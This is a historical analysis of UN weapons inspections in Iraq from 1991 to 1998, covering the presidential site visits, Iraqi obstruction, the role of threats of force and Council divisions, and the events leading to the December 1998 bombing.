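Twenty diplomats and more than 70 inspectors visited the eight sites between 26 March and 2 April. Jayantha Dhanapala, the UN's under-secretary-general for disarmament, headed the group, and Charles Duelfer led the inspectors. Annan (1998) forwarded reports by both men in *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*.

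The visits were meant to provide a baseline for later inspections by recording where the buildings were and what they were for. Duelfer stressed that they were not a search and that Iraq had been given more than a month to prepare. According to the Arms Control Association, UNSCOM had not expected any major discoveries. Inspectors went into about 1,000 buildings. If their three entry teams worked ten hours a day for all seven days, they had about twelve minutes per building, including travel between buildings.

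The inspectors found no banned material at the presidential sites and very little else. The sites outside Baghdad had no documents or computers, and most buildings were largely empty. In Baghdad, a few government offices still had some papers and computers. The Republican Palace was bare, including the part Iraq described as the president's. Iraq said it had cleared the buildings because it expected to be bombed.

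The Iraqis helped in some ways. When nobody could find a key, they were often ready to break down the door, even a steel one. But they often outnumbered the inspectors by five to one or more, which slowed the work. Saddam's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, attended most of the visits. UNSCOM's informants had named him as head of the committee that directed the concealment, but Duelfer praised his "constructive presence".

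The arguments were mostly about what inspectors could record. Iraq objected to aerial photography, satellite positioning equipment, detailed sketches of buildings and the examination of computers and state papers. It also let UNSCOM's helicopter land only once. When Duelfer would not continue without aerial photographs, the Iraqis stopped discussing the matter with him and appealed to Annan, who supported the inspectors. Duelfer was still uneasy because Iraq had learned that it could bypass a chief inspector. He also complained that some of the diplomats had argued Iraq's case against his experts.

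Duelfer then asked for 24 hours' notice if Iraq changed a site's boundaries. General Amer Rashid refused to put this in writing, because it would imply that inspectors had a continuing right to come back. He said Iraq had agreed only to visits over a limited period. The memorandum gives this reading little support. It provided for "initial and subsequent entries" with no end date, and in it Iraq reaffirmed Resolution 715, under which monitoring was also open-ended. But Duelfer and Rashid did not settle the question, and Duelfer warned the Council that it would come up again.

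### Hidden weapons or papers

Iraq would have emptied the rooms at the palaces before the inspectors arrived whether it was hiding weapons, hiding secret files, or only trying to save the furniture from an air raid. The empty rooms are therefore poor evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

Evidence from after 2003 is more useful. It includes the Iraq Survey Group's findings and a 2004 CIA review, quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*. The CIA review concluded from captured documents and interviews that Iraq's major concealment operations had ended in 1995. If that is right, Iraq probably had no hidden arsenal to move into or out of the palaces in 1998.

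It is harder to rule out that Iraq was protecting papers. In March 1998 UNSCOM discovered Iraqi documents from 1993 about destroying, removing and safeguarding records of banned missile work. That July its inspector found the air force's record of chemical bombs. In a captured Iraqi file, the defence minister calls for an investigation into why a UN team had found documents of this kind, which suggests he did not want inspectors to have them. The Iraq Survey Group also believed that the regime wanted to keep the ability to rebuild its programmes, and technical papers would have helped it do so.

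Little evidence connects hidden weapons documents with the palaces. Mahdi Obeidi, who headed the centrifuge programme, buried the most famous hidden nuclear documents in his garden, along with centrifuge parts, and handed them over in 2003. Iraq may have had something to hide at Radwaniyah, however, because several Iraqis later said they had dumped anthrax near the palace there in 1991. Inspectors took soil samples at the site in 1998 without difficulty, but a few samples would not show much about such a large area.

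### Deterrence by doubt

After the 2003 invasion, many people decided that Saddam had been bluffing. According to this theory, known as deterrence by doubt, he wanted Iran and his enemies at home to suspect that he still had weapons, so he obstructed inspectors just enough to stop them from clearing him. *Beware of Dog*, an essay in a Yale student journal, argues for this view and notes that Hans Blix also considered it, along with simpler explanations such as pride.

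The best evidence for the theory comes from Saddam. American forces captured him in December 2003, and the FBI agent George Piro questioned him over several months. In June 2004 Saddam told Piro that Iran was the main reason he had not let the inspectors return. He said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about what the United States might do.

This is only partly an admission of bluffing. Saddam was explaining why he kept inspectors out after 1998, not why he closed the palaces in 1997. He also said that inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to hit Iraq hardest, and a government can want to hide its weak points without wanting anyone to believe it has anthrax. He was also a prisoner awaiting trial, with good reason to present a disastrous decision as a strategy.

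Iraq's public statements also fit the theory poorly. *Beware of Dog* says that Saddam was claiming to have weapons he did not have, but his government denied having any. UNSCOM reported in April 1998 that Iraq had perhaps never denied having weapons as categorically as in the previous six months. Defenders of the theory can reply that a known liar's denials leave plenty of doubt. That is true, but if denials support the theory just as boasts would, the theory is very hard to refute.

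Bluffing about having weapons would also have been very expensive. The Washington Institute estimated in early 1997 that Iraq had already lost more than $100 billion in oil revenue by failing to satisfy the Security Council. In the recordings of Saddam's meetings, his ministers discuss how to close UNSCOM's files, not how to keep them open, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence of a bluff. Saddam may have noticed that doubt about his weapons was useful, especially after the inspectors had gone, but there is little evidence that a bluff explains the disputes between 1996 and 1998.

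### Saddam's protection

Iraq was more likely protecting the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which kept Saddam alive and watched the other services for disloyalty. Inspectors searching these organizations' offices for missile files could also have seen floor plans, radio equipment and duty rosters, which a foreign government could have used to plan an air strike or a coup.

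If Iraq was concerned about Saddam's security, its resistance should have been strongest at the sites most closely tied to his protection, even when they held nothing banned. Iraq should also have objected more to what inspectors recorded than to which rooms they entered, and its resistance should have eased when the terms of a visit reduced the risk to him.

Iraq's behaviour fits this explanation fairly well. Three of the four sites where it delayed the March 1996 team belonged to the Republican Guard or the Special Republican Guard, though the fourth, the Ministry of Irrigation, fits less well. At the palaces, Iraqi officials broke down steel doors for the inspectors but argued about photographs, coordinates and sketches. Officials hiding missile parts would presumably have objected more to opening rooms than to recording the sites.

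Iraq also told the inspectors it was worried about who would see the information they collected. UNSCOM replied that it was totally safe, but Iraq had good reason not to believe this. UNSCOM had been listening to the Iraqi security services' radios for two years. Iraq had been tapping inspectors' supposedly secure calls and obtaining copies of their faxes, and by early 1998 at the latest it knew that Israel was helping them. According to the CIA review, Iraqi leaders took UNSCOM's investigation of Iraqi concealment as proof that the weapons were a pretext for overthrowing them.

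This explanation also has some difficulties. Any government that expected air strikes would object to foreigners recording the coordinates of its buildings, whoever worked in them. The outsides of the palaces were hardly secret, and the Iraqis asked why UNSCOM needed a helicopter to photograph them when it already had pictures from the U-2. Fear for Saddam's safety might explain why Iraq wanted American inspectors out in 1997, but not why it moved factory equipment away from the cameras.

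*Sanctions with Inspectors* gives this fear a smaller role. It finds evidence that the inspectors' demands threatened Saddam's rule, but mostly from later in the decade, especially after 1998. For the earlier years, it puts more weight on Iraq's belief that sanctions would never end. The two motives probably reinforced each other, since a government that expects nothing in return for cooperating has little reason to let foreigners study its ruler's bodyguards.

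### Why deeper searches met more resistance

Saddam had used the same units to hide weapons and to guard himself. UNSCOM had sound reasons to investigate them, since the Special Republican Guard had hidden missile equipment in 1991. But as inspectors got closer to the concealment system, they also got closer to Saddam, so letting them in became more dangerous for him even if the weapons were gone. When Iraq refused, UNSCOM became more suspicious and asked to see more sites of the same kind.

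Refusals at these sites were also weaker evidence of hidden weapons than refusals elsewhere. To use invented figures, suppose a state with hidden weapons would turn inspectors away from a bodyguard headquarters nine times in ten, and a state without any would do so eight times in ten. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the state has weapons by only 1.125. At a pesticide factory the rates might be six in ten and one in twenty, so a refusal would multiply the odds by twelve. Iraq's refusals after 1995 were mostly at sites like the headquarters, but many people outside Iraq treated them as if they were at sites like the factory.

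UNSCOM could make access less threatening by agreeing to limits, as it did for sensitive sites and later for the palaces. The Ministry of Defence inspection in March 1998 suggests that modest limits could work. At the palaces, inspectors gave a month's warning, went with an escort of diplomats and only spot-checked papers and computers. Saddam had much less to fear under these terms, but any weapons or files in the palaces would have been gone before the inspectors arrived.

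## Whether threats of force secured access

Iraq agreed to open its palaces in February 1998, while American forces were gathering in the Gulf. Many people concluded from such episodes that Iraq let inspectors in when it feared an attack and the Security Council was united. Murphy (2000), in *Responding to Saddam*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, stressed force. Jessica Mathews stressed both force and unity in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq: A New Approach* (2002), writing that military force would achieve nothing without political resolve behind it.

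The table lists the main confrontations, with most entries taken from the United Nations chronology. "None recorded" means that neither that chronology nor the Arms Control Association's mentions a threat of force over that dispute. The Council votes on resolutions, but statements by its president need every member's agreement.

| Date | What Iraq refused | Council response | Force | How long | What inspectors got |
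|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Access to uranium enrichment equipment | Statement; Resolution 707 in August (unanimous) | None recorded, but Iraq feared another war | 6 days | Photographs, and later the equipment |
| September 1991 | UNSCOM's use of its own helicopters | Statements | US put an air force wing on alert | 18 days from the first blocked team | Iraq's written consent |
| September 1991 | Letting inspectors leave with nuclear documents | Statement threatening enforcement | Threatened | 4 days | The documents |
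| October 1991 – November 1993 | Long-term monitoring | Resolution 715 (unanimous); statements | None recorded over this demand | 25 months | Formal acceptance |
| July 1992 | Entry to the Agriculture Ministry | Statement: "material and unacceptable breach" | US threats | About 3 weeks | A search by a restricted team, which found nothing |
| January 1993 | UNSCOM flights into Iraq | Two statements warning of "serious consequences" | Air and missile strikes | 12 days | Flights |
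| June – September 1993 | Cameras at two missile test stands | Statement warning of "serious consequences" | US missile strike over a separate matter | 3½ months | Working cameras |
| October 1994 | Cooperation, unless sanctions ended | Resolution 949 (unanimous) | US troops sent to Kuwait | A few weeks | Renewed cooperation |
| March and June 1996 | Entry to guard headquarters and similar sites | Statements; Resolution 1060 (unanimous) | None recorded | Up to 17 hours in March; at least 10 days in June | Late entry in March; new rules in June, soon broken |
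| November 1996 – February 1997 | Removal of missile engines for analysis | Statement | None recorded | 3 months | The engines |
| June 1997 | Entry to several sites | Resolution 1115 (unanimous) | None recorded | Refusals resumed in September | No lasting change |
| September – November 1997 | Entry to three "presidential" sites, then work with Americans | Resolution 1134 (five abstentions); Resolution 1137 (unanimous) | US build-up | 3 weeks for the Americans | The full staff back, but no palaces |
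| December 1997 – February 1998 | Entry to eight presidential sites | Statements; Resolution 1154 afterwards (unanimous) | US build-up | About 10 weeks | Escorted visits to emptied buildings |
| August – November 1998 | Inspections, then all UNSCOM's work | Resolutions 1194 and 1205 (both unanimous) | US and British strikes imminent | 3 months | A promise of cooperation |

Force or the threat of it came before many of Iraq's retreats, but the inspectors often got much less than they had asked for.

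### Three weeks outside the Agriculture Ministry

On 5 July 1992 a team led by Major Karen Jansen tried to enter the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad. UNSCOM had what it considered reliable information that the building held weapons archives, chiefly on missiles. Iraq refused to let the team in. Its news agency said the ceasefire resolution did not cover departments dealing with "well-known civilian matters", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors in Standoff at Iraq Ministry* (1992). The argument was weak because Resolution 707 demanded access to every facility. The next day the Council called the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach". This wording was serious because a breach of the ceasefire terms could give other states grounds to resume the war.

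Jansen's team stayed outside to keep watch. Demonstrators threw eggs and fruit at the inspectors while Iraqi guards held the crowd back, The Independent reported. Ekéus flew to Baghdad but failed to secure access. Tariq Aziz offered to admit "impartial" experts, but not Jansen's team. Then a man attacked the inspectors with a skewer, and this time the guards did not intervene. UNSCOM withdrew the team after 18 days outside, according to The Independent's *Iraqi attack leads to UN pull-back*.

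The United States, Britain and France were by then considering force. Aziz said that "threats will change nothing", but within days *Baghdad ready to climb down* (Doyle and Usborne, 1992) reported hints of a compromise. Ekéus reached a deal with Iraq on 26 July. Under its terms, no American, British or French inspector could take part in the search, and the team would stay out of the minister's private office, which Iraq said would be degraded by a foreign inspection. The Los Angeles Times (1992) noted that the accord did not guarantee the inspectors' safety in the following weeks.

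A team led by Achim Biermann of Germany finished searching the ministry on 29 July. It found no direct evidence of banned weapons, though Biermann said Iraq could have removed material beforehand, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors Come Up Empty* (1992). UNSCOM later said the evidence was consistent with Iraq having done so. Iraq had had three weeks to empty the building, and no team had been parked outside for the last few days.

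American threats probably did get the inspectors in. The Council had condemned Iraq but had not itself threatened force, which the Arms Control Association sees as an early sign of disagreement among the Council's members. Iraq had also won some say over which nationalities could inspect it, and in 1997 it tried to exclude Americans altogether. Ekéus did not expect the deal to change much. Iraq had promised not to interfere again, but he said that from experience he could not "take that for granted", according to the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Chief U.N. inspector hopes Iraqis serious* (1992).

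### The air strikes of January 1993

The clearest success for force came six months later. Iraq had moved anti-aircraft missiles into southern Iraq, where the United States and its allies had banned Iraqi flights. On 6 January 1993 the allies demanded their removal and said they would give no further warning. The next day Iraq refused to let UNSCOM's aircraft land in Baghdad. On 8 January the Council called the refusal another material breach, and on 11 January it repeated its warning.

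American, British and French aircraft bombed air defence sites in the south on 13 January. (The United Nations chronology lists the raids under 19 January, but Murphy dates them from the 13th.) On the 15th President Bush gave Iraq until 4 p.m. Washington time to approve an UNSCOM flight. Iraq refused to guarantee the aircraft's safety. It then offered to admit UNSCOM's aircraft case by case, in the *Letter dated 16 January 1993 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (United Nations, 1993). American cruise missiles hit a nuclear facility at Zaafaraniyah, near Baghdad, on the 17th, and aircraft struck the south again on the 18th. On 19 January Iraq told UNSCOM that its flights could resume.

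Murphy judges the January 1993 episode by the strategist Thomas Schelling's four tests for compellence, the use of force or threats to make an opponent do something. The opponent has to be better off complying, the demand has to be definite, the opponent needs a last clear chance to avoid harm, and the coercer has to share some of the risk. Murphy thinks the episode passed all four. Bush had demanded a specific act by a specific hour, and sanctions relief was still formally available to Iraq. Murphy regards the American strikes of September 1996, over an Iraqi attack on the Kurds, and of December 1998 as punishment, because Iraq could not have stopped them by meeting a specific demand.

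This is a persuasive account of why the flights resumed, but Iraq may also have wanted a fresh start with Bill Clinton, who became president the next day. Murphy goes further and links the strikes to UNSCOM's best period, which followed them. The inspectors' reports don't support that link for the first five months after the strikes. In February Iraq threatened to shoot down an UNSCOM helicopter, and in June it missed two deadlines for handing over chemical weapons equipment. UNSCOM told the Council that month, in the United Nations' *Fifth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993), that the situation was "essentially unchanged".

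### The cameras at the missile test stands

On 6 June 1993 UNSCOM told Iraq that it would install cameras at two stands where Iraq tested rocket engines. Iraq refused the next day. It argued that permanent cameras would amount to long-term monitoring under Resolution 715, which it had never accepted. General Amer Rashid called UNSCOM's attempt to start monitoring early "very clever". He had told inspectors in April that Iraq would discuss monitoring only together with paragraph 22, the clause on ending the oil ban.

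Iraq was also refusing to hand over some chemicals and equipment for destruction, because it wanted to reuse them in industry. On 18 June the Council warned Iraq of serious consequences over both disputes. Iraq gave way on the chemicals and equipment but not on the cameras. On 26 June the United States fired just over 20 cruise missiles at Iraq in response to an alleged plot to assassinate former President Bush. The attack was not formally connected to the camera dispute, but Iraqi officials can hardly have ignored it.

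The *Sixth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (United Nations, 1993) describes a compromise that Ekéus arranged in Baghdad in July. Technicians would install, test and maintain the cameras but leave them switched off. Inspectors could visit the stands whenever they wished, and Iraq would announce each rocket test in time for them to attend. Iraq also said for the first time that it was ready to comply with the monitoring plans.

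Experts from both sides met in New York from 31 August to 10 September. Iraq wanted a second round of talks in Baghdad, where it hoped to settle the remaining weapons questions and so reach paragraph 22. UNSCOM refused to hold those talks until the cameras were running. Iraq agreed on 23 September, and the cameras came on two days later. This time UNSCOM had used the talks as leverage, without a deadline for an attack.

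At the Baghdad talks in October, Iraq named the suppliers of its critical equipment for the first time. It tried to make UNSCOM declare the information adequate before seeing it, but UNSCOM refused. In November, Aziz consulted Council members in New York, and on the 26th Iraq formally accepted Resolution 715 in the hope of ending sanctions.

Iraq made its most important concession on access after two years of refusal, when its leaders expected to gain from it. Strikes earlier that year may have made further defiance look dangerous, but they don't explain why Iraq kept asking about paragraph 22. According to the United Nations, UNSCOM reported few problems with access in 1994, apart from shots fired at a convoy and a crowd that stoned a helicopter.

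### How the Council divided

Even Cuba, which had voted against the ceasefire terms in April 1991, joined the Security Council's unanimous votes for Resolutions 707 and 715 later that year. The members still voted together on Resolution 1115 in June 1997, but by then they had softened their language. Eytan Fisch argued in *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (Washington Institute, 1997) that the Council had responded with "diminishing vigor", noting that it had last found Iraq in "material and unacceptable breach" in June 1993, over the cameras. A former senior UNSCOM official told Murphy that Iraq took the absence of such findings as a sign of division and weakness.

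Resolution 1115 announced that the Council intended to ban responsible Iraqi officials from travelling abroad if Iraq's cooperation had not improved by October. Iraq then blocked access to more sites. On 23 October the Council adopted Resolution 1134, which moved the deadline to April 1998. Five members, including China, France and Russia, abstained even on this milder measure. Six days later Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave.

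The order briefly reunited the Council, which unanimously imposed the travel ban on 12 November. But the members agreed only on condemning Iraq and imposing minor sanctions. When the United States threatened to attack that month, the Council did not support the threat, and Russia negotiated the inspectors' return. The travel ban ended after Richard Butler reported in May 1998 that Iraq had sufficiently improved access, but he was never able to report that Iraq had done enough to end the oil embargo.

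Russia, France and China gradually moved away from the US position for several reasons. All three had given up trade with Iraq, and the Arms Control Association also mentions energy deals, the suffering of Iraqi civilians and weariness with repeated crises. The Soviet Union had signed an alliance with Iraq in 1972, sold it arms and still had some 7,830 civilian advisers there in 1990, though it voted for every resolution against Iraq before the war. After the war, according to a scholar Murphy quotes, it worried that the United States would dominate the Middle East.

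Joseph Cirincione adds in the Carnegie report that the oil-for-food programme let Iraq choose its trading partners, so it could reward friendly governments with contracts. However, exports under the programme began only in December 1996, and France and Russia had favoured gradual sanctions relief by 1994, so the contracts may have strengthened their position but did not create it. Cirincione also writes that Russia and China, with Chechnya, Taiwan and Tibet in mind, feared setting a precedent for foreign powers to use force over internal disputes. France, Russia and China all held that only the Council could authorise an attack.

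### Lost fear or lost hope

If the Council's response weakened as Fisch describes, Iraq had less to fear from defying it. Murphy blames the Clinton administration for using force to punish Iraq rather than to enforce a specific demand, and for tying sanctions relief to Saddam's removal as well as to disarmament. In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Pauly argues that Iraq went on believing the threats but stopped believing that compliance would end the sanctions.

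Pauly rates the threats as highly credible throughout the 1990s, and even more so in 2002 and 2003, so their credibility cannot explain why Iraq conceded in some years and not in others. His other ratings did change:

| Period | Credibility of promised relief | Severity of threats | Did Iraq make concessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | High | High | Yes |
| 1991–93 | Medium | High | Yes |
| 1994 | Low | High | No |
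| 1995 | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| 1996–98 | Low | Medium | No |
| 2002 | Low | High | Yes, it readmitted inspectors |
| 2003 | Lower still | Higher still | No |

Belief in relief matches Iraq's concessions almost perfectly until 2002.

His explanation fits the long disputes best. It accounts for Iraq's acceptance of monitoring in November 1993 and much of the quarrel over the cameras. It also fits October 1994, when Iraq tried to force an end to sanctions after its concessions had failed to end them, and August 1998, when it suspended cooperation with the inspectors although American forces had massed against it six months earlier.

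Pauly's account explains the short crises much less well. Iraq let flights resume under bombardment in January 1993. It readmitted the American inspectors in November 1997, agreed to open the palaces in February 1998 and promised full cooperation on 14 November 1998, when an attack was imminent. The last three fall in a period that Pauly codes as having no concessions and little hope of relief. He could reasonably answer that Iraq was only buying time, and that he is mainly interested in whether it revealed its weapons programmes, but then his coding is of little use for explaining access to particular sites.

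Murphy's emphasis on force explains these crises well, along with the car-park standoff of September 1991 and Iraq's troop withdrawal in October 1994. It doesn't explain why Iraq released the missile engines in early 1997 without any recorded threat, or why it dropped its August 1995 deadline for ending cooperation after Hussein Kamel defected. A united Council doesn't seem to have been essential either, since Iraq backed down in November 1997 and February 1998 when the Council was divided over using force.

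Threats of force worked best when Iraq could comply through one visible act that revealed nothing new, such as letting an aircraft land. They worked badly when Iraq had to volunteer information or tolerate inspectors indefinitely. They also could not undo a delay, because a government needs days or weeks to assemble a credible threat and guards can empty an office in an afternoon. The inspectors held in a Baghdad car park in 1991 did better because they already had the documents.

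Pauly's single "high" rating for threats also doesn't distinguish between bombing and invasion. In a recorded meeting shortly before the bombing of December 1998, Vice President Taha Ma'ruf said the United States would not invade, since its reputation was fading "in Somalia and other places". Saddam agreed that a full war was unlikely but expected air strikes, which he thought he could survive. In 2002, facing a threat to his rule, he readmitted inspectors though he had little reason to hope for relief.

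The fourteen episodes in the table are not a controlled test. They involved many of the same people, who learned from each crisis how to handle the next. Council unity, American patience and Iraqi hopes of sanctions relief all declined over roughly the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. Governments also threatened force mostly in the worst disputes, which makes threats look less effective than they were. The table also leaves out the hundreds of inspections that Iraq allowed, some of them perhaps because it remembered the air strikes of January 1993.

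### Inspectors backed by troops

The Carnegie report, published in August 2002, proposed making the threat of force permanent through what Mathews called "coercive inspections". The Security Council would create an Inspections Implementation Force to support the UN inspectors, and an invasion would follow if Iraq obstructed them.

Charles Boyd, a retired American air force general, proposed backing the inspectors with an armoured cavalry regiment on the Jordanian border, one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The chief inspector would choose the sites and decide when he needed an escort. During an escorted inspection, Iraqi troops and aircraft in the area would have to stay still or be attacked. The chief inspector could also withdraw his team and call for an air strike to destroy a site. Boyd thought the disarmament phase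 would take less than two years.

The plan paired its threat with a promise that the United States would give up unilateral military action as long as the inspections were working. Mathews warned that Washington would have to convince Iraq that the plan was "not a ruse", because a government that expected an invasion anyway would have every reason to keep its weapons. She also insisted that Washington not use the force to collect unrelated intelligence, a lesson from UNSCOM.

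The design made that promise hard to believe. Boyd wanted the force to be small and international enough not to look like an army seeking an excuse to invade, but also able to become an invasion force quickly. Mathews would have let the United States keep regime change as its declared policy. She thought any deadline would encourage Iraq to stall, but keeping an army on the border creates one. In early 2003 the Pentagon told the White House that the troops it had mobilised could not stay at high readiness through the summer heat.

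Critics could also object, with strong evidence, that the government supplying most of the troops might prefer war to a successful inspection. Pauly quotes Bush telling an interviewer in April 2002, four months before the report appeared, that he had made up his mind "that Saddam needs to go". The journalist Steve Coll called the administration's diplomacy "a test designed for Saddam to fail". Troops could have opened any building in Iraq, but they could not have produced records of the weapons Iraq had secretly destroyed in 1991. A government looking for a reason to invade could have treated the missing records as obstruction.

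The Council never created the force, and inspectors returned in November 2002 without an escort. American troops were assembling nearby, and Hans Blix recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and witnesses for the inspectors. In February 2003 he and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, urged Iraqi officials over dinner in Baghdad to be more forthcoming. Husam Amin, who had dealt with inspectors for years, replied that war was coming whatever Iraq did.

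## Who ended the inspections in December 1998, and what was lost

Richard Butler withdrew his inspectors from Iraq on 16 December 1998, and American and British forces began bombing that night. Saddam Hussein had not expelled the inspectors, though many newspapers later wrote that he had. But his government had already halted their work twice that year, and it refused to let them back afterwards.

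### Two halts and a reversal

In the summer of 1998 Washington was trying to avoid a confrontation. *U.S. Fought Surprise Inspections* (Gellman, 1998) reported that the Clinton administration had spent months secretly discouraging UNSCOM from making surprise inspections. Madeleine Albright telephoned Butler about this on 4 August. Iraq suspended disarmament inspections the next day anyway, but let monitoring continue within limits.

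The Security Council responded in Resolution 1194 of 9 September by promising a "comprehensive review" of Iraq's compliance once Iraq resumed full cooperation. Iraq wanted the review to lead to the end of the oil ban under paragraph 22, but according to Arms Control Today, the Council's plan of 30 October did not provide for any immediate or automatic lifting of sanctions. On 31 October Iraq stopped all of UNSCOM's work, including monitoring.

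Butler told the Council on 4 November that he could no longer give it any assurance about Iraq's weapons. As the United States and Britain prepared to attack, he decided on the evening of 10 November to withdraw his staff, who left for Bahrain the next day. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999) records that he first consulted the Council's president, the IAEA and Chile, whose air force had a contingent in Iraq.

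Kofi Annan appealed twice to Saddam to change course. On 14 November Tariq Aziz replied that Iraq would resume cooperation. IPS reported that Clinton had already ordered the strikes and that he called them off. Aziz had attached a list of Iraq's wishes for the review, which looked rather like conditions. Iraq then had to send a clarification, printed in The Irish Times' *Iraqi letter revised twice*, that the wishes were "not linked" to its decision and that its earlier restrictions were void.

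The Council accepted this but said it would judge Iraq by its "unconditional and sustained cooperation" in all of the inspectors' work. The United States and Britain warned that they would attack without further notice if Butler reported that Iraq had broken its word, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Era Apparently Ended by American and British Bombardment* (1998). The inspectors returned on 17 November.

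### Twelve sets of documents

Butler began by requesting documents, and on 17 November he sent Aziz a list of twelve sets. The list, which appears in UNSCOM's *Letter dated 20 November 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), included records of VX production in 1990, two officials' diaries, the minutes of the committee that had decided what to hide, and the air force's chemical bomb record, which Iraqi officials had taken back in July.

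Iraq handed over one set of documents, 64 pages about a missile unit, but UNSCOM's first reading suggested they did not contain what it had asked for. Iraq said the other documents did not exist, could not be found or were irrelevant. Some of its explanations were hard to believe. The commander of the missile force had just published memoirs that mentioned a report he wrote in January 1991 on Iraq's remaining missiles and warheads. Iraq said he had taken notes from the report and then destroyed it. UNSCOM asked for the notes and pointed out that the superiors he had sent the report to should have the original.

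Iraq also refused to supply anything new on biological weapons, because the comprehensive review would decide whether Iraq had more to do. But the Council had agreed to hold the review only if Iraq cooperated first.

Iraq offered to work with UNSCOM on three technical questions: the missing mustard shells, the tail sections of its R-400 bombs and the pits where it had hidden special warheads. The chairman agreed to all three in *Letter dated 30 November 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (Butler, 1998), but warned that these missions would not delay his report on Iraqi cooperation, which he expected to finish in two or three weeks.

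### What the inspectors could and could not inspect

Most monitoring visits went ahead normally. Between October and mid-December, UNSCOM recorded about 100 missile, 57 chemical and 84 biological inspections, along with 70 import checks. Inspectors checked their tags on 249 permitted missiles and found no modifications to the missiles. They also inspected 213 tagged pieces of chemical equipment. They found undeclared dual-use equipment at several sites, including a fermenter control unit, but no banned activity.

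Iraqi officials also refused to let a chemical team photograph bombs on 5 December, and on 11 December they told another team that it could not inspect a site because it was a Friday. They withheld the kind of missile test data that Iraq had supplied before August, and interrupted interviews. Iraq said it had no authority over one undeclared site, which belonged to an Iranian opposition group, and left UNSCOM to negotiate.

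The searches for hidden documents and weapons material went worst. Butler (1998), in *The Iraq Crisis*, described six of them, which a single team carried out between 8 and 12 December:

| Site | What happened |
|---|---|
| Taji military facility | Iraq called it sensitive but did not object |
| Special Security Organization cable office | The same |
| Baath Party office | The team did not get acceptable access |
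| Former Special Security Organization headquarters | The team got in after agreeing terms, but Iraq had emptied the building and would not say where the contents were |
| Apparently a private house | Two female inspectors walked through briefly with the residents' permission |
| Military Industrialization Corporation offices | A small team got in, and judged that Iraq had expected it and prepared the site |

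The Baath Party office caused the most publicised dispute. Butler wrote that UNSCOM had "solid evidence" of banned material there. Iraq wanted to apply the 1996 rules for sensitive sites, and Amer Rashid accused UNSCOM of breaking an agreement. Butler replied that he and Aziz had agreed new rules in December 1997. Iraq also demanded a formal letter saying what the inspectors were looking for, which would have defeated the purpose of a surprise search. Butler cancelled the rest of the team's programme after finding that Iraq had prepared some sites in advance.

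Butler sent his report to Annan on 15 December. He acknowledged that Iraq had cooperated with most monitoring inspections but concluded that it "did not provide the full cooperation it promised" and had imposed new restrictions. He added that Iraq's conduct had "ensured that no progress was able to be made" on disarmament.

### The nuclear inspectors' letter

In a very short letter the day before, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, had reported that Iraq had provided "the necessary level of cooperation" for his inspectors to complete their work "efficiently and effectively". The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the British investigation into the 2003 war, adds that Iraq had said it would keep cooperating on the few remaining nuclear questions.

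The two reports are consistent. The IAEA had few questions left and wasn't searching party offices, while UNSCOM was asking for papers about the regime's decision to deceive it. ElBaradei also applied a standard that was easier to meet. He judged whether his inspectors had been able to complete their tasks, while Butler judged whether Iraq had given the full cooperation the Council demanded.

Annan told the Council that UNSCOM's report presented "a mixed picture", and suggested three options. The Council could decide that Iraq had not yet earned a comprehensive review, give Iraq more time to show its commitment, or hold the review anyway to establish what disarmament had achieved since 1991. The Council chose none of them because its members were still discussing the reports when the bombing started.

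### Whether Iraq broke its promise

Iraq's ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, told the Council on the first night of bombing that Butler had picked out five incidents from 300 inspections since 18 November (United Nations, *Iraq Contends International Law Flouted*, 1998). The figure of 300 may be too high, since UNSCOM's monitoring teams counted roughly that many from October onwards, but nobody seriously disputed that the great majority had gone smoothly.

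Hamdoon's ratio is still a poor measure of cooperation. It counts a routine visit to a dairy the same as a search for concealed records, though Iraq had far more reason to obstruct the search. It also leaves out the eleven sets of documents that Iraq did not hand over. Iraq had promised unconditional cooperation and then set conditions at the Baath Party office, so it broke its promise as the Council had defined it. That breach does not show that the office contained weapons. Butler's report did not include his evidence for the site, and Iraq had other reasons to keep foreigners out of the ruling party's files.

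Several governments that opposed the bombing accepted that Iraq was at fault. Sweden's ambassador said it was not difficult to say who was to blame for the crisis, although he objected that the Council had been "presented with a fait accompli". Disarmament Diplomacy counted nine Council members who spoke against the strikes that night and five who spoke for them. Russia and China went further and blamed Butler. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's ambassador, said Butler had "grossly abused his authority" and given a distorted picture of events in Iraq.

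### Butler's talks with American officials

The accusation against Butler rests mainly on reports in the American press. The New York Times reported that he had briefed American officials on his conclusions by 11 December. According to the Washington Post, officials then helped shape his text in several conversations on the 14th, at secure facilities in the American mission to the UN. Norm Dixon quotes both reports in the left-wing Australian paper Green Left, along with a later Post story in which administration officials admitted that they had known the wording in advance and had tried to influence it, though one said only "at the margins".

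A New York diplomat described as "generally sympathetic to Washington" told the Post that Butler had deliberately written a justification for war. The diplomat thought the same facts could have supported a much milder report. Other officials alleged that Butler had played down the problems when he met Annan and visited Moscow and Paris. Butler denied all of it. He said on 17 December that his report came from UNSCOM's experts and "danced to no one's tune".

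The officials' admission makes it very likely that Washington had some part in the wording. But the main facts did not come from the American mission. In November, Butler had published Iraq's refusals to supply documents, and members of the Council had supported his requests for the documents. American influence would have mattered more to the conclusion, where a few words could change how a mixed record appeared.

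His claim of "no progress" was too strong, because inspectors did make small advances in accounting for Iraq's weapons. In early December, Iraqi officers helped a team mark the pits that had held special warheads. Iraq also admitted importing growth media it had never declared, though only after another team showed it the evidence.

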